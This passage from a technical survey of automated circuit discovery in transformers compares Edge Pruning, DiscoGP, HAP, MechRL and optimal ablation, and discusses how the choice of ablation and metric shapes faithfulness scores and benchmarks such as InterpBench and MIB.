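With θ = 0, the switch is exactly 0 in about 3% of draws, exactly 1 in another 3%, and between 0 and 1 in the rest. With θ = 5, it is exactly 1 in 98% of draws, and with θ = −5 it is exactly 0 in 98%. The random part, u, does not depend on θ, so we can calculate how changing θ would change the output, which gradient descent requires.

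The distribution also lets training penalise the expected number of edges in use instead of the sum of the switches. The probability that a switch is nonzero is σ(1.5(θ + ln 11)), which changes smoothly with θ. In the OR network, two undecided edges with θ = 0 count as 1.95 edges, and their random values often add up to less than 1, which damages the output. One edge at θ = 5 and the other at −5 count as only 1.02 edges, and the gate almost always works. Training therefore pushes edges clearly on or off, but it keeps only one of the two branches, because the second adds to the penalty without improving the output. Learned masks, like ACDC, therefore tend to leave out backups.

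After training, Bhaskar and colleagues averaged the switches to get the share of edges to keep, then chose the rounding threshold that kept that share. The threshold was usually between 0.2 and 0.8.

### From subnetwork probing to Edge Pruning

The approach began as a way to test whether a model has learned grammar. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) looked for subnetworks of the language model BERT that could label parts of speech, analyse sentence structure or recognise names. They learned hard concrete masks over the model's weights, setting the masked weights to zero, and trained a small classifier on the output. Researchers usually trained a larger classifier on the unmodified model instead, but that classifier could learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model had learned.

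For their comparison with ACDC, Conmy and colleagues dropped the classifier and blended clean and corrupted activations instead of scaling weights towards zero. Their version still selected whole nodes.

Edge Pruning selects the edges themselves, which complicates running the model. Normally all the components read from the same residual stream, but here each one receives its own mixture of clean and corrupted signals. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store every component's output separately and sum them for each recipient, which takes more memory. They also found that it was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone, so they gave each node a mask too. An edge is kept only if its own mask and its sending node's mask are both on, so the search can remove all of a node's outgoing edges at once.

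### How Edge Pruning compares with ACDC and EAP

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-2 small, using one set of prompts to find circuits and another to score them. On single-template IOI and the gendered-pronoun task, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods in larger circuits and slightly more faithful in small ones. It clearly outperformed them on Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates. On the latter, its circuit with 98.8% of edges removed was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 96.8% removed, which had 2.65 times as many edges.

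The table compares circuits of equal size, with 96.6% of edges removed, on the 30-template version of IOI. All the runs used one H100 GPU.

| Method | KL divergence, 200 examples | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

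Bhaskar and colleagues give 0.69 as the divergence for choosing between the two names at random, so the ACDC circuit does worse than guessing. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with more data because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each.

Edge Pruning has an advantage in this table because it trains on KL divergence, the measure reported there, which EAP can't use. But its circuits also matched the full model's answer more often than the other methods' circuits did on the IOI and pronoun tasks, so its lead isn't limited to KL divergence. Bhaskar and colleagues did not include EAP-IG, which is usually more faithful than EAP. With zero ablation, Edge Pruning also recovered both compiled tracr circuits perfectly, as ACDC had.

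The largest model they searched was CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and a graph of 3.87 million edges. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)". They found one circuit for prompts that begin with an instruction and another for prompts that begin with three solved examples. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs.

| | Edges | Accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Same answer as full model |
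|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82% | 90% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the model's edges and comes within 3 percentage points of its accuracy. However, each circuit disagrees with the model on about one prompt in ten (last column), which the accuracy figures don't show. The circuits share 653 edges, which suggests that the model handles both kinds of prompt in much the same way. Bhaskar and colleagues could interpret only a small region, where one head attends from an operator ("and" or "or") to the term before it, and a later head attends from the next term back to the operator. They suspect that these two heads compute the value of the expression but did not confirm it.

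A single run also does not settle which edges belong in the circuit. Across 12 runs with different random seeds on each of three GPT-2 tasks, the circuits had almost the same size and faithfulness, but any two typically had an edge overlap of only 0.5 to 0.7. The overlap depends heavily on the loss. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran Edge Pruning on IOI with a KL divergence loss, and the least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 0.34. With a loss that rewards only the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.06, although the circuits were smaller and more accurate on average. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that matching the whole output distribution makes the circuits look more consistent because it forces the search to keep edges irrelevant to the task.

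### DiscoGP: training for completeness

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, objected that a patched circuit never runs alone, because the corrupted activations still carry information. Their method, DiscoGP, sets everything outside the circuit to zero. It learns masks for individual weights as well as edges, and minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Faithfulness:** the negative log probability that the circuit gives to the full model's answer.
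- **Completeness:** how far the complement's answers are from being evenly spread over the options.
- **Sparsity:** the expected share of weights and edges kept.

DiscoGP also uses a random relaxation, but it rounds each mask to 0 or 1 every time it runs the model, so each edge is either fully kept or fully removed. It uses the unrounded values only to calculate gradients.

On IOI, the circuit kept 2% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights, and chose the right name every time. The complement was right 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. ACDC's circuit was right only 52% of the time, but the comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage because it selected its edges by patching and was then tested with zero ablation. Yu and colleagues support zero ablation by reporting that an edge's clean and corrupted values on IOI have an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point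 in exactly the same direction. But the two prompts are nearly identical, and the task may depend only on the small difference between them, so the high similarity does not show that patching is too weak.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) has since applied DiscoGP to speech models. Neither DiscoGP nor Edge Pruning does much to identify which neurons matter. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) compared them with a new method that removes neurons as well as larger components. Edge Pruning kept every MLP layer on every task, and DiscoGP's weight masks removed almost no complete neurons. The new method removed most of the neurons, and the remaining circuits still performed the tasks well.

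### HAP: attribution first, then pruning

Edge Pruning takes over a hundred times as long as EAP on a small dataset. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines the two in a method called HAP. It uses EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges, then runs Edge Pruning on the rest, with the EAP scores as starting values for the masks. Syed and colleagues had already recommended running EAP before ACDC.

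On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds Edge Pruning took alone. The two methods had nearly the same KL divergence (0.188 for HAP and 0.190 for Edge Pruning) and logit difference (3.42 and 3.48).

Filtering first with EAP may discard edges that only matter in combination. The S-inhibition heads are clearly at risk because their edges tend to score near zero. EAP lost some of them when used alone to produce a small circuit. HAP kept all four (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) because its first stage uses a very low cut-off. This shows a lenient filter can be safe, but Gu and colleagues tested only one task in one model and did not tune the cut-off, so a filter this lenient might still discard important edges in other tasks or models.

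### MechRL: one policy for many behaviours

Every method so far starts from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward, to learn a search procedure that carries over to new behaviours. The program, called a policy, starts with the 3,000 edges of GPT-2 small that EAP-IG scores highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove all the edges leaving one component, or stop. It then receives a measure of how faithful the remaining circuit is.

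Khadka measures faithfulness as f = 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence with every edge removed. A circuit with k edges left out of K has the value

Φ = w(1 − k/K) − λ · max(0, τ − f),

and the reward for a step is the change in Φ. The first term rewards removing edges, and the second applies only when faithfulness drops below a target τ. In the experiments, w was 1, λ was 5 and τ was the faithfulness of the full set of 3,000 edges. Removing 30 edges therefore earns 30/3,000 = 0.01 if faithfulness stays above the target. If it ends up 0.01 below, the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is −0.04.

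Khadka trained the policy on twelve behaviours, four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, with different wording or function signatures. Khadka then froze it and tested it on seven new behaviours. The table shows the frozen policy's results, the results after brief further training on each new behaviour, and the smallest ACDC circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Faithfulness is in brackets.

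| New behaviour | Frozen policy, edges | After further training | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 (0.995) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) |
| Country–capital | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72, its best) |
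| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) |

The frozen policy reached a faithfulness of 0.997 on gendered pronouns but only 0.83 on the simple syllogism. It did transfer something useful, since policies trained from scratch on each new behaviour, for more than twice as long, produced circuits 1.3 to 3.3 times larger than its own on six of the seven behaviours. The policy also did more than follow the EAP-IG ranking, as 30–50% of the edges it kept would not have been in a top-k circuit of the same size.

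But ACDC's circuits are far smaller, and the policy saves no computation overall. Using it on one behaviour takes about 2,500 forward passes, fewer than ACDC needs, but the further training adds about 40,000 and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka presents the result as evidence that a search procedure can be learned, and concedes that the policy is not the best way to find a circuit.

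### Optimising the score that judges the circuit

All these methods adjust a circuit until its score is good, and researchers then cite the same score, or a closely related one, as evidence that the circuit is right. With more than 30,000 adjustable masks, a search may find edges that reproduce the model's output in a way the full model does not. Subnetwork probing could do this to some extent even in Conmy and colleagues' reset network, which had no mechanism to find. Choosing what to remove can create a behaviour as well as reveal one. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a mask over an image classifier's weights enabled it to perform new tasks.

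Testing on held-out prompts detects one form of the problem, in which the masks exploit peculiarities of the 200 training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their IOI circuits on 36,084 other prompts, so memorising the training set can't explain their results. MechRL's tests on held-out behaviours show instead that the policy generalises. But on each new behaviour the policy still receives the faithfulness score after every cut, and Khadka keeps the most faithful of several attempts.

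Testing on held-out prompts of the same kind can't detect a wrong route that works on all of them. For example, Chen, Jin and colleagues took the edges shared by many IOI circuits found with DiscoGP, then searched for the smallest subset that still did the task. Only three edges remained, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, these edges give the right name 86.7% of the time. But head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which normally works against the right answer.

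The three-edge circuit probably counts names. Nothing feeds the head's query or key, so it attends to all positions equally. It then lowers the logit of "John" twice and that of "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" ahead. More prompts from the same templates would not reveal this, because the wrong name always appears twice, but prompts that repeat both names might. GPT-2 small still gives the right name the higher logit on 77% of Wang and colleagues' prompts of this type, whereas a circuit that only counts names should do no better than chance.

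Faithfulness can also be a poor guide when choosing between circuits from the same search. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by the same method, and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on held-out tests. The methods included one that learns edge masks. In one group of these pairs, scored with zero ablation, the more faithful circuit scored an average of 11.75 percentage points lower. That average leaves out pairs in which the more faithful circuit did better, so it does not show how common the problem is.

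Adding more criteria to the objective does not solve the problem, because the search then optimises those too. DiscoGP trains the complement to perform at chance level, so a complement at chance is no longer independent evidence of completeness. When Chen, Jin and colleagues added a penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit, they found two IOI circuits that were both 100% accurate and whose complements were about 46% accurate. The two circuits shared only 96 edges out of 2,351.

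A stronger check uses a measurement that the search did not optimise. Bhaskar and colleagues removed each of a circuit's edges in turn, once from the circuit and once from the full model, and compared the damage. Every edge that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, which is evidence that the circuit relies on some of the same connections. Some edges mattered only to the circuit, possibly because the model has backups that the circuit lacks. The comparison covers only edges in the circuit, so it can't reveal important edges that the search missed.

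## 2024: how the choice of ablation and metric changes the circuit

The faithfulness score that these searches optimise depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. Miller and colleagues kept other researchers' published circuits fixed and varied how they ablated the rest of the model. The IOI circuit, with a published score of 87%, scored anywhere from below 0% to well above 100%.

### Six choices

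Miller and colleagues break an ablation experiment down into six choices. The last two columns show what Wang and colleagues chose when they tested the IOI circuit by hand and what ACDC uses.

| Choice | Options | Manual IOI test | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads, neurons, learned features | heads | heads and MLP layers |
| Component | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | nodes | edges |
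| Value | zero, mean, resample, added noise | mean | resample |
| Token positions | treat all alike, or keep only those the circuit specifies | specific | all |
| Direction | noising or denoising | noising | noising |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | complement | complement |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices, though some came close. For example, ACDC and the manual study of Greater-Than differ only in that ACDC patches edges and the manual study patches paths.

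What counts as a good result depends on whether the test uses noising or denoising, and whether it targets the circuit or its complement. Noising the circuit should destroy the behaviour, while noising the complement should preserve it. In a corrupted run, denoising the circuit should restore the behaviour, while denoising the complement should not.

### The IOI circuit measured again

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of heads joined by particular edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating nodes. This test leaves every connection between the circuit's heads intact, including connections outside the circuit. For instance, the previous token heads could still send their output directly to the name movers.

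When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the score rose substantially. When they also took the circuit's token positions into account, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit produced a larger logit difference in favour of the right name than the full model did. This version of the test best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed. The extra connections in the node test must, on balance, have lowered the logit difference.

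Other changes also moved the score:

- **Value:** Resampling from the three-name prompts gave lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was clear for node ablation but could have been chance for edge ablation.
- **Token positions:** Ablating the complement without regard to the circuit's token positions lowered the score.
- **Order of the names:** The circuit scored higher on prompts where the repeated name comes first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave…") than on prompts where it comes second.
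- **Size of the averaging set:** The score kept rising as the average covered more three-name prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. A likely reason is that a small average still carries traces of individual names. A name that appears in one of seven prompts makes up a seventh of the average at its position, but only a hundredth if there are a hundred prompts.

The score of the published circuit for the Docstring task was just as sensitive to the test method. At the edge level, it was much better with mean ablation than with resample ablation, and it dropped when Miller and colleagues kept only the token positions that the circuit specifies. They concluded that the circuit performs significant computation at other positions.

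### Two ways to average

Even with the ablation fixed, there are two ways to turn results on many prompts into one percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives

(4 + 2) / (4 + 0.5) = 133%.

Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives

(4/4 + 2/0.5) / 2 = (100% + 400%) / 2 = 250%.

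Wang and colleagues used the ratio of averages, which gave a substantially lower figure on their circuit than the average of ratios. The average of ratios is fragile because it divides by the model's logit difference on each prompt, which can be close to zero. If the model's logit difference on the second prompt were 0.01 instead of 0.5, that prompt would score 20,000%. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

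The ratio of averages avoids this problem, but it lets errors cancel. A circuit whose logit difference is 2 too high on half the prompts and 2 too low on the other half scores 100%. On the IOI circuit, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Later work still often uses a ratio of averages, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does with mean ablation. Reporting the spread across prompts as well would show how much the errors cancel.

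### A compiled model with two correct circuits

A score on GPT-2 small might be disputed only because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore studied the two Tracr models on which ACDC had done poorly with corrupted activations. Tracr compiled both from short programs, so the purpose of every part is known.

One of them, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of the tokens so far that are x. For the list y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. It has two layers with one head each, but the program does not use the first head or the second MLP layer. That leaves four nodes: the input, the first MLP layer, the second layer's head and the output.

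Information about which tokens are x's reaches the head through the MLP layer. The head also has an edge directly from the input, but the only thing it uses from that edge is each token's position in the list. Whether this edge belongs to the circuit depends on the ablation:

1. **Resample ablation.** Take z, w, w, y, x as the corrupted list. The fourth token is x in the clean list and y in the corrupted one, but both are in position 4. The head receives the same position information as before, so replacing the edge's value changes nothing and the circuit does not need the edge.
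2. **Zero ablation.** Setting the edge to zero deletes the position information. The head can no longer do its job, so the circuit needs the edge.

Conmy and colleagues had scored their algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, although the algorithms searched with resample ablation. This scoring penalized the algorithms for omitting an edge that made no difference under resample ablation.

Head importance scoring and subnetwork probing had a second mismatch. They selected nodes, so their circuits could include a useless edge between two important nodes. After Miller and colleagues adapted both methods to select edges and used the resample-ablation circuit as the answer key, all three algorithms perfectly recovered the circuits of both compiled models.

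### Which choices are mistakes?

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts alone does not define a best circuit, because the ablation partly determines the task. On IOI, zero ablation asks for a circuit that works out that a name should come next and then which name. Averaging over three-name prompts supplies the first part and asks only for the second. Both are reasonable questions with different answers. (An average over ordinary text would also remove most of the information that a name comes next, so the reference set matters as much as the type of ablation.)

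The choice of granularity, direction and set also depends on what the researcher wants to know, but that doesn't justify every difference between experiments. Someone who claims that particular edges at particular positions produce a behaviour should ablate the other edges and positions. The 87% figure comes from testing a larger circuit than the one Wang and colleagues drew. A small averaging set adds noise, and scoring a search against a reference circuit from a different ablation is an error.

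The replacement value is the hardest choice to classify, because it can add information as well as remove it. Miller and colleagues give an example from Pythia-2.8B, which can name whether a famous athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean-ablating the whole model leaves an accuracy of about 33%, as expected from guessing. Resample ablation gives 0%, because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the model answers for that athlete. The published circuit for this task also scores 0% under resample ablation, although the researchers who found it were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find the entire circuit.

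How much the ablation value matters varies widely. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples to answer addition problems with the sum plus one. It ablated the attention heads that supply the extra one. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt all returned the model to ordinary addition.

The results are less stable when the ablation covers most of the network. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) took Docstring circuits found with resample ablation and tested them under mean ablation. A circuit in Llama-3.2-1B still had an accuracy of 0.92, while circuits in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-1B scored 0.00. Circuits that still worked under a different ablation generally kept most of the graph, which suggests that sensitivity grows with the number of edges ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found a similar contrast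 with zero ablation in models of 410 million parameters or more. Ablating whole source components left accuracy at 35–90%, but ablating edge by edge left it at 0.5% or less.

A better experimental design can sometimes make results depend less on the choice of ablation. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. At identifying backup heads, this ranking scored from 0.60 with zero ablation to 0.75 with mean ablation, where 0.5 is chance. Their own method, which compares each head's effect with and without the name movers, scored 0.94 to 0.97 across the four replacement values they tried.

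### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that there is a best replacement value for measuring how much a component matters. They ask how well the model could perform without the component, and distinguish two ways a replacement can cause damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts false information, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by putting the model into a state that never occurred in training.

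Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely answers and relies entirely on one component. If the component's information is removed, the model can do no better than give each answer 50%, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from a prompt with the other answer, the model gives the wrong answer 100%. The divergence is then infinite and, unlike the 0.69, does not measure the loss of information.

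Optimal ablation minimises spoofing by overwriting the component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X)).

Here M(X) is the full model's output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output with the component set to the constant a, and L is the KL divergence between the two outputs. Because a is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about which prompt the model is processing.

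No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Suppose an experimenter picks at random from three values that would give average losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 if each were used throughout. The random replacement has an expected loss of 0.5, while the best constant has a loss of 0.2 or less, because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The result also covers zero and mean ablation, since both use constants. Any loss above that of the best constant is therefore due to spoofing. The proof does not cover resampling from a paired corrupted prompt, because that prompt shares its wording with the clean one and so carries some information about it.

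The mean can be a poor constant when later components respond nonlinearly. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 equally often, and the next component squares it. The result is always 1, so the activation carries no information that the model uses. Mean ablation sets the activation to 0, a value it never takes, so the square becomes 0 and the component that produced the activation looks important. Optimal ablation would set it to 1 or −1, which keeps the square at 1 and correctly shows no loss.

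On IOI in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson ablated each head and MLP layer separately. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 18% of the loss from resampling a random IOI prompt. If their argument is right, most of the loss measured with these other methods comes from the replacement, not from the missing component. Optimal ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with resampling from a paired three-name prompt, the highest of any method, compared with 0.83 with mean ablation and 0.59 with zero ablation.

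### Searching with fitted constants

The best constants depend on which edges the circuit contains, so a search like ACDC would have to refit them for every edge it tests. Li and Janson instead use a mask-learning method called uniform gradient sampling (UGS) to adjust the constants and the circuit at the same time.

UGS gives each edge a number θ, its estimated probability of belonging to the circuit. At each step it sets the edge's switch as follows:

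- to a random value between 0 and 1, with probability w = θ(1 − θ)
- to 1 (kept), with probability θ − w/2
- to 0 (ablated), with probability 1 − θ − w/2.

An undecided edge with θ = 0.5 gets a switch value between 0 and 1 25% of the time, and one with θ = 0.9 only 9% of the time. UGS uses these intermediate values to update θ. With the other switches fixed, the average slope of the loss as one switch moves from 0 to 1 equals the loss with the edge minus the loss without it. Sampling the slope at random points therefore estimates the effect of removing the edge altogether, whereas attribution patching uses the slope at one end. The estimate is only approximate because UGS samples many edges at once and they interfere with each other.

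The method updates a component's constant only through edges that are fully ablated. Otherwise it would fit the constant to work when blended with the clean value. A run takes one to two hours on an A100 GPU, about the same as ACDC in Li and Janson's setup.

UGS can also search with the usual replacement values. With paired three-name prompts, it found an IOI circuit of 385 edges with a KL divergence of 0.220, while the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence had about 800. At any given circuit size, UGS achieved a lower divergence than ACDC, EAP or a method based on the hard concrete distribution, on both IOI and Greater-Than and with every replacement value tested.

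Fitted constants improved the scores further. Among IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the best under optimal ablation had a divergence 32% lower than the best under paired resampling, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling from a random IOI prompt. Random resampling does badly because the prompts use different templates, so the words at the same position rarely match.

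*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits the constants before the search begins. It starts each constant at the component's mean activation and adjusts it by gradient descent while the rest of the model is intact. Any discovery method, including the attribution methods, can then use the constants in place of corrupted activations. But a constant fitted with only one component ablated may not suit that component when thousands of other edges are ablated too.

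### Can a fitted constant help the circuit?

A constant carries no information about which name is right on a particular prompt, but it can change how the remaining components behave. Using one constant for each node of GPT-2 small, shared by all the node's outgoing edges, gives about 19,000 adjustable numbers. Adjusting them might cause components that do not normally produce the behaviour to do so, much as fine-tuning might.

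Li and Janson tested this by fitting constants to random circuits. The table shows KL divergences for circuits of 400–500 edges on IOI and 200–300 on Greater-Than. To save time, they fitted the constants for 200 steps instead of the usual 10,000.

| Replacement value | IOI, UGS circuit | IOI, random circuits | Greater-Than, UGS circuit | Greater-Than, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over task prompts | 0.264 | 4.529 | 0.033 | 1.010 |
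| Random task prompt | 1.779 | 6.527 | 0.056 | 2.109 |
| Paired corrupted prompt | 0.191 | 4.264 | 0.021 | 1.785 |
| Fitted constant | 0.176 | 2.723 | 0.029 | 0.900 |

Fitted constants improve random circuits, but these circuits still perform far worse than the ones UGS found, so the constants alone can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary edges. This is weaker evidence about circuits found by search, because a search can select the edges that work best with fitted constants, and random sampling is unlikely to find them.

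Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model does not normally use for the task. They think this is unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste the model's capacity. But GPT-2 small does have backup name movers for indirect object identification. If backup heads respond linearly to the strength of an upstream signal, as Ahmad and colleagues proposed, then fitting the ablation constant could amount to setting that signal to whatever level makes the circuit perform best.

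They also argue that the manual circuits, which researchers built from a detailed understanding of the tasks, fare better under optimal ablation. With that method, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's on IOI and 42% lower on Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower on IOI and 70–84% lower on Greater-Than. This supports optimal ablation if the manual circuits are close to right. It could also mean fitted constants make up for what a circuit lacks, which would narrow the gap between good circuits and mediocre ones.

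Other researchers test their explanations with less favourable replacement values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation. In early experiments, a stricter test that substitutes values from other pretraining text had been much harder to pass. The paper argues that pushing the network outside its plausible range should hurt performance much more often than it helps. This argument does not apply to optimal ablation, which searches for values that help.

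*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) takes the opposite approach to Li and Janson. It splits a model's weight matrices into small components and labels some of them unimportant for a given input. If the labels are right, removing any mixture of the unimportant components, fully or partly, should not change the output. There are too many mixtures to try them all, so the method samples some at random and uses gradient ascent to search for others that change the output as much as possible. Passing this test is a much stronger result than passing with one favourable set of constants.

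### KL divergence or logit difference

The choice of metric can remove whole classes of components from a circuit. Negative name movers are the clearest case. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 between the only two possible answers, and deleting an edge from either type of head changes it by 1:

| Edge deleted | New logit difference | Change | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a name mover | 2.5 | −1 | 0.020 |
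| From a negative name mover | 4.5 | +1 | 0.011 |

With logit difference as its metric, ACDC always makes the second deletion, because the score rises. With KL divergence, both deletions register as damage, but the second only about half as much, because the model was already nearly certain of "Mary" and that probability had little room to rise. At a KL threshold of 0.015, ACDC would keep the first edge and delete the second. This may partly explain why its IOI runs with KL divergence recovered the negative name movers only at low thresholds.

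Logit difference measures success at the task, and a subnetwork can score higher than the full model. Li and Janson point out that a model may be less accurate on one kind of prompt in exchange for better performance on other text. A circuit chosen for accuracy would leave out the components responsible for that trade-off, even though they affect the model's answers. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output distribution is from the full model's, so a circuit never improves its score by outperforming the model. It also makes better use of limited data, since each prompt provides the model's entire output distribution instead of one correct answer.

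Logit difference is still the better metric for a researcher who wants to know only how the model separates the two names. But a researcher who searches with it cannot conclude from the result that nothing in the model works against the right answer.

A circuit can score well on either metric without reproducing the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same IOI circuits with three ablations. The table gives normalised faithfulness in logit difference and, in brackets, the share of GPT-2 small's errors on which the circuit also chose the wrong name.

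| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.96 (15%) | 0.64 (41%) | 0.91 (10%) |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 (12%) | 0.89 (25%) | 0.87 (8%) |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 (42%) | 0.91 (51%) | 0.99 (44%) |
| Edge Pruning, 256–268 edges | 1.49 (11%) | 1.00 (18%) | 0.97 (15%) |

The ranking depends on the ablation. Edge Pruning's circuits are the closest to 1 under resample ablation and the furthest from it under mean ablation. The manual circuit reproduces more of the model's errors under resample ablation than under mean ablation, but it agrees with the model on fewer of the prompts the model gets right (91% instead of 99.5%).

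All three automated methods searched with KL divergence, which should reward a circuit for reproducing the model's errors. But GPT-2 small chooses the wrong name on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts, so these errors barely affect the average. When Zhang and colleagues gave the errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, the share of errors the circuit reproduced under mean ablation rose from 9% to 37%, while its agreement with the model on the other prompts fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

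They had more success adding attention heads at particular token positions back to the manual circuit. On new prompts, 63 such additions raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on the other prompts by only 0.4 percentage points. In one error they traced, the model answers "Vanessa" instead of "Katie". The restored heads make a name mover attend less to "Katie" and a negative name mover attend more to it. Both changes favour "Vanessa", but a circuit without negative name movers would include only the first.

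## 2024–2025: benchmarks with built-in circuits and shared scoring

By 2024 there were many methods for finding circuits but no dependable way to rank them. Some comparisons used hand-found circuits as the answer key, while others reported faithfulness using prompts, metrics and ablations that differed from paper to paper. *InterpBench* provided a more reliable answer key by training small networks to contain a known circuit. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) made results comparable by scoring every method on the same language models under the same conditions.

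### Why hand-found circuits make a poor answer key

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, measured how often resampling a single component changes GPT-2 small's answer on IOI. The average was 2.8% of prompts for components in the hand-found circuit and 0.9% for components outside it. But the two groups overlapped, and about a quarter of the circuit's components had no more effect than a typical component outside it. (These figures exclude the first MLP layer, which changed the answer 99.9% of the time but which Wang and colleagues had not studied.)

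Backup heads may explain some of the small effects inside the circuit, or the circuit may include the wrong parts. Nobody knows the true circuit, so when a search method's result differs from this answer key, either could be wrong.

The correct circuit in a model compiled with Tracr is known for certain, but compiled models are very different from trained networks. Most of their weights are zero, and each piece of information has its own dimensions, whereas trained networks often store several pieces in the same dimensions. A method that works on compiled models may therefore fail on trained ones.

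### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* is a collection of 86 small transformers. For 85 of them, Gupta and colleagues started from a Tracr program, such as one that detects spam keywords or one that removes repeated tokens. They assigned each part of the program to a head or MLP layer in a new transformer, then trained the transformer so that each of these components computed its assigned part. The new models have up to four heads per layer, which leaves some heads outside the circuit. The last model implements a simplified IOI circuit with one duplicate token head, one S-inhibition head and one name mover.

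The training method builds on an earlier technique, interchange intervention training:

1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the program on the base input, but overwrite one of its variables with the value it has on the source input.
3. Run the transformer on the base input, and overwrite the component assigned to that variable in the same way.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights to bring the two outputs closer together.

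This technique never intervenes on components outside the circuit, so they can still affect the output. Suppose a network is trained to compute 3x + 2 by adding the outputs of three nodes, A, B and C, and only A belongs to the intended circuit. Training might produce A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x. For x = 1, the network correctly outputs 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Replacing A's value with its value for x = 5 gives 15 + 1 + 1 = 17, which is also correct, since 3 × 5 + 2 = 17. But replacing only B's value with its value for x = 5 gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, when the output should have stayed at 5 because B is outside the circuit.

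Gupta and colleagues added a loss that penalises this. At each step, their strict version also picks a component outside the circuit, replaces its value with the one it takes on the source input, and trains the network to still give the correct answer for the base input. In the example, B would have to become constant.

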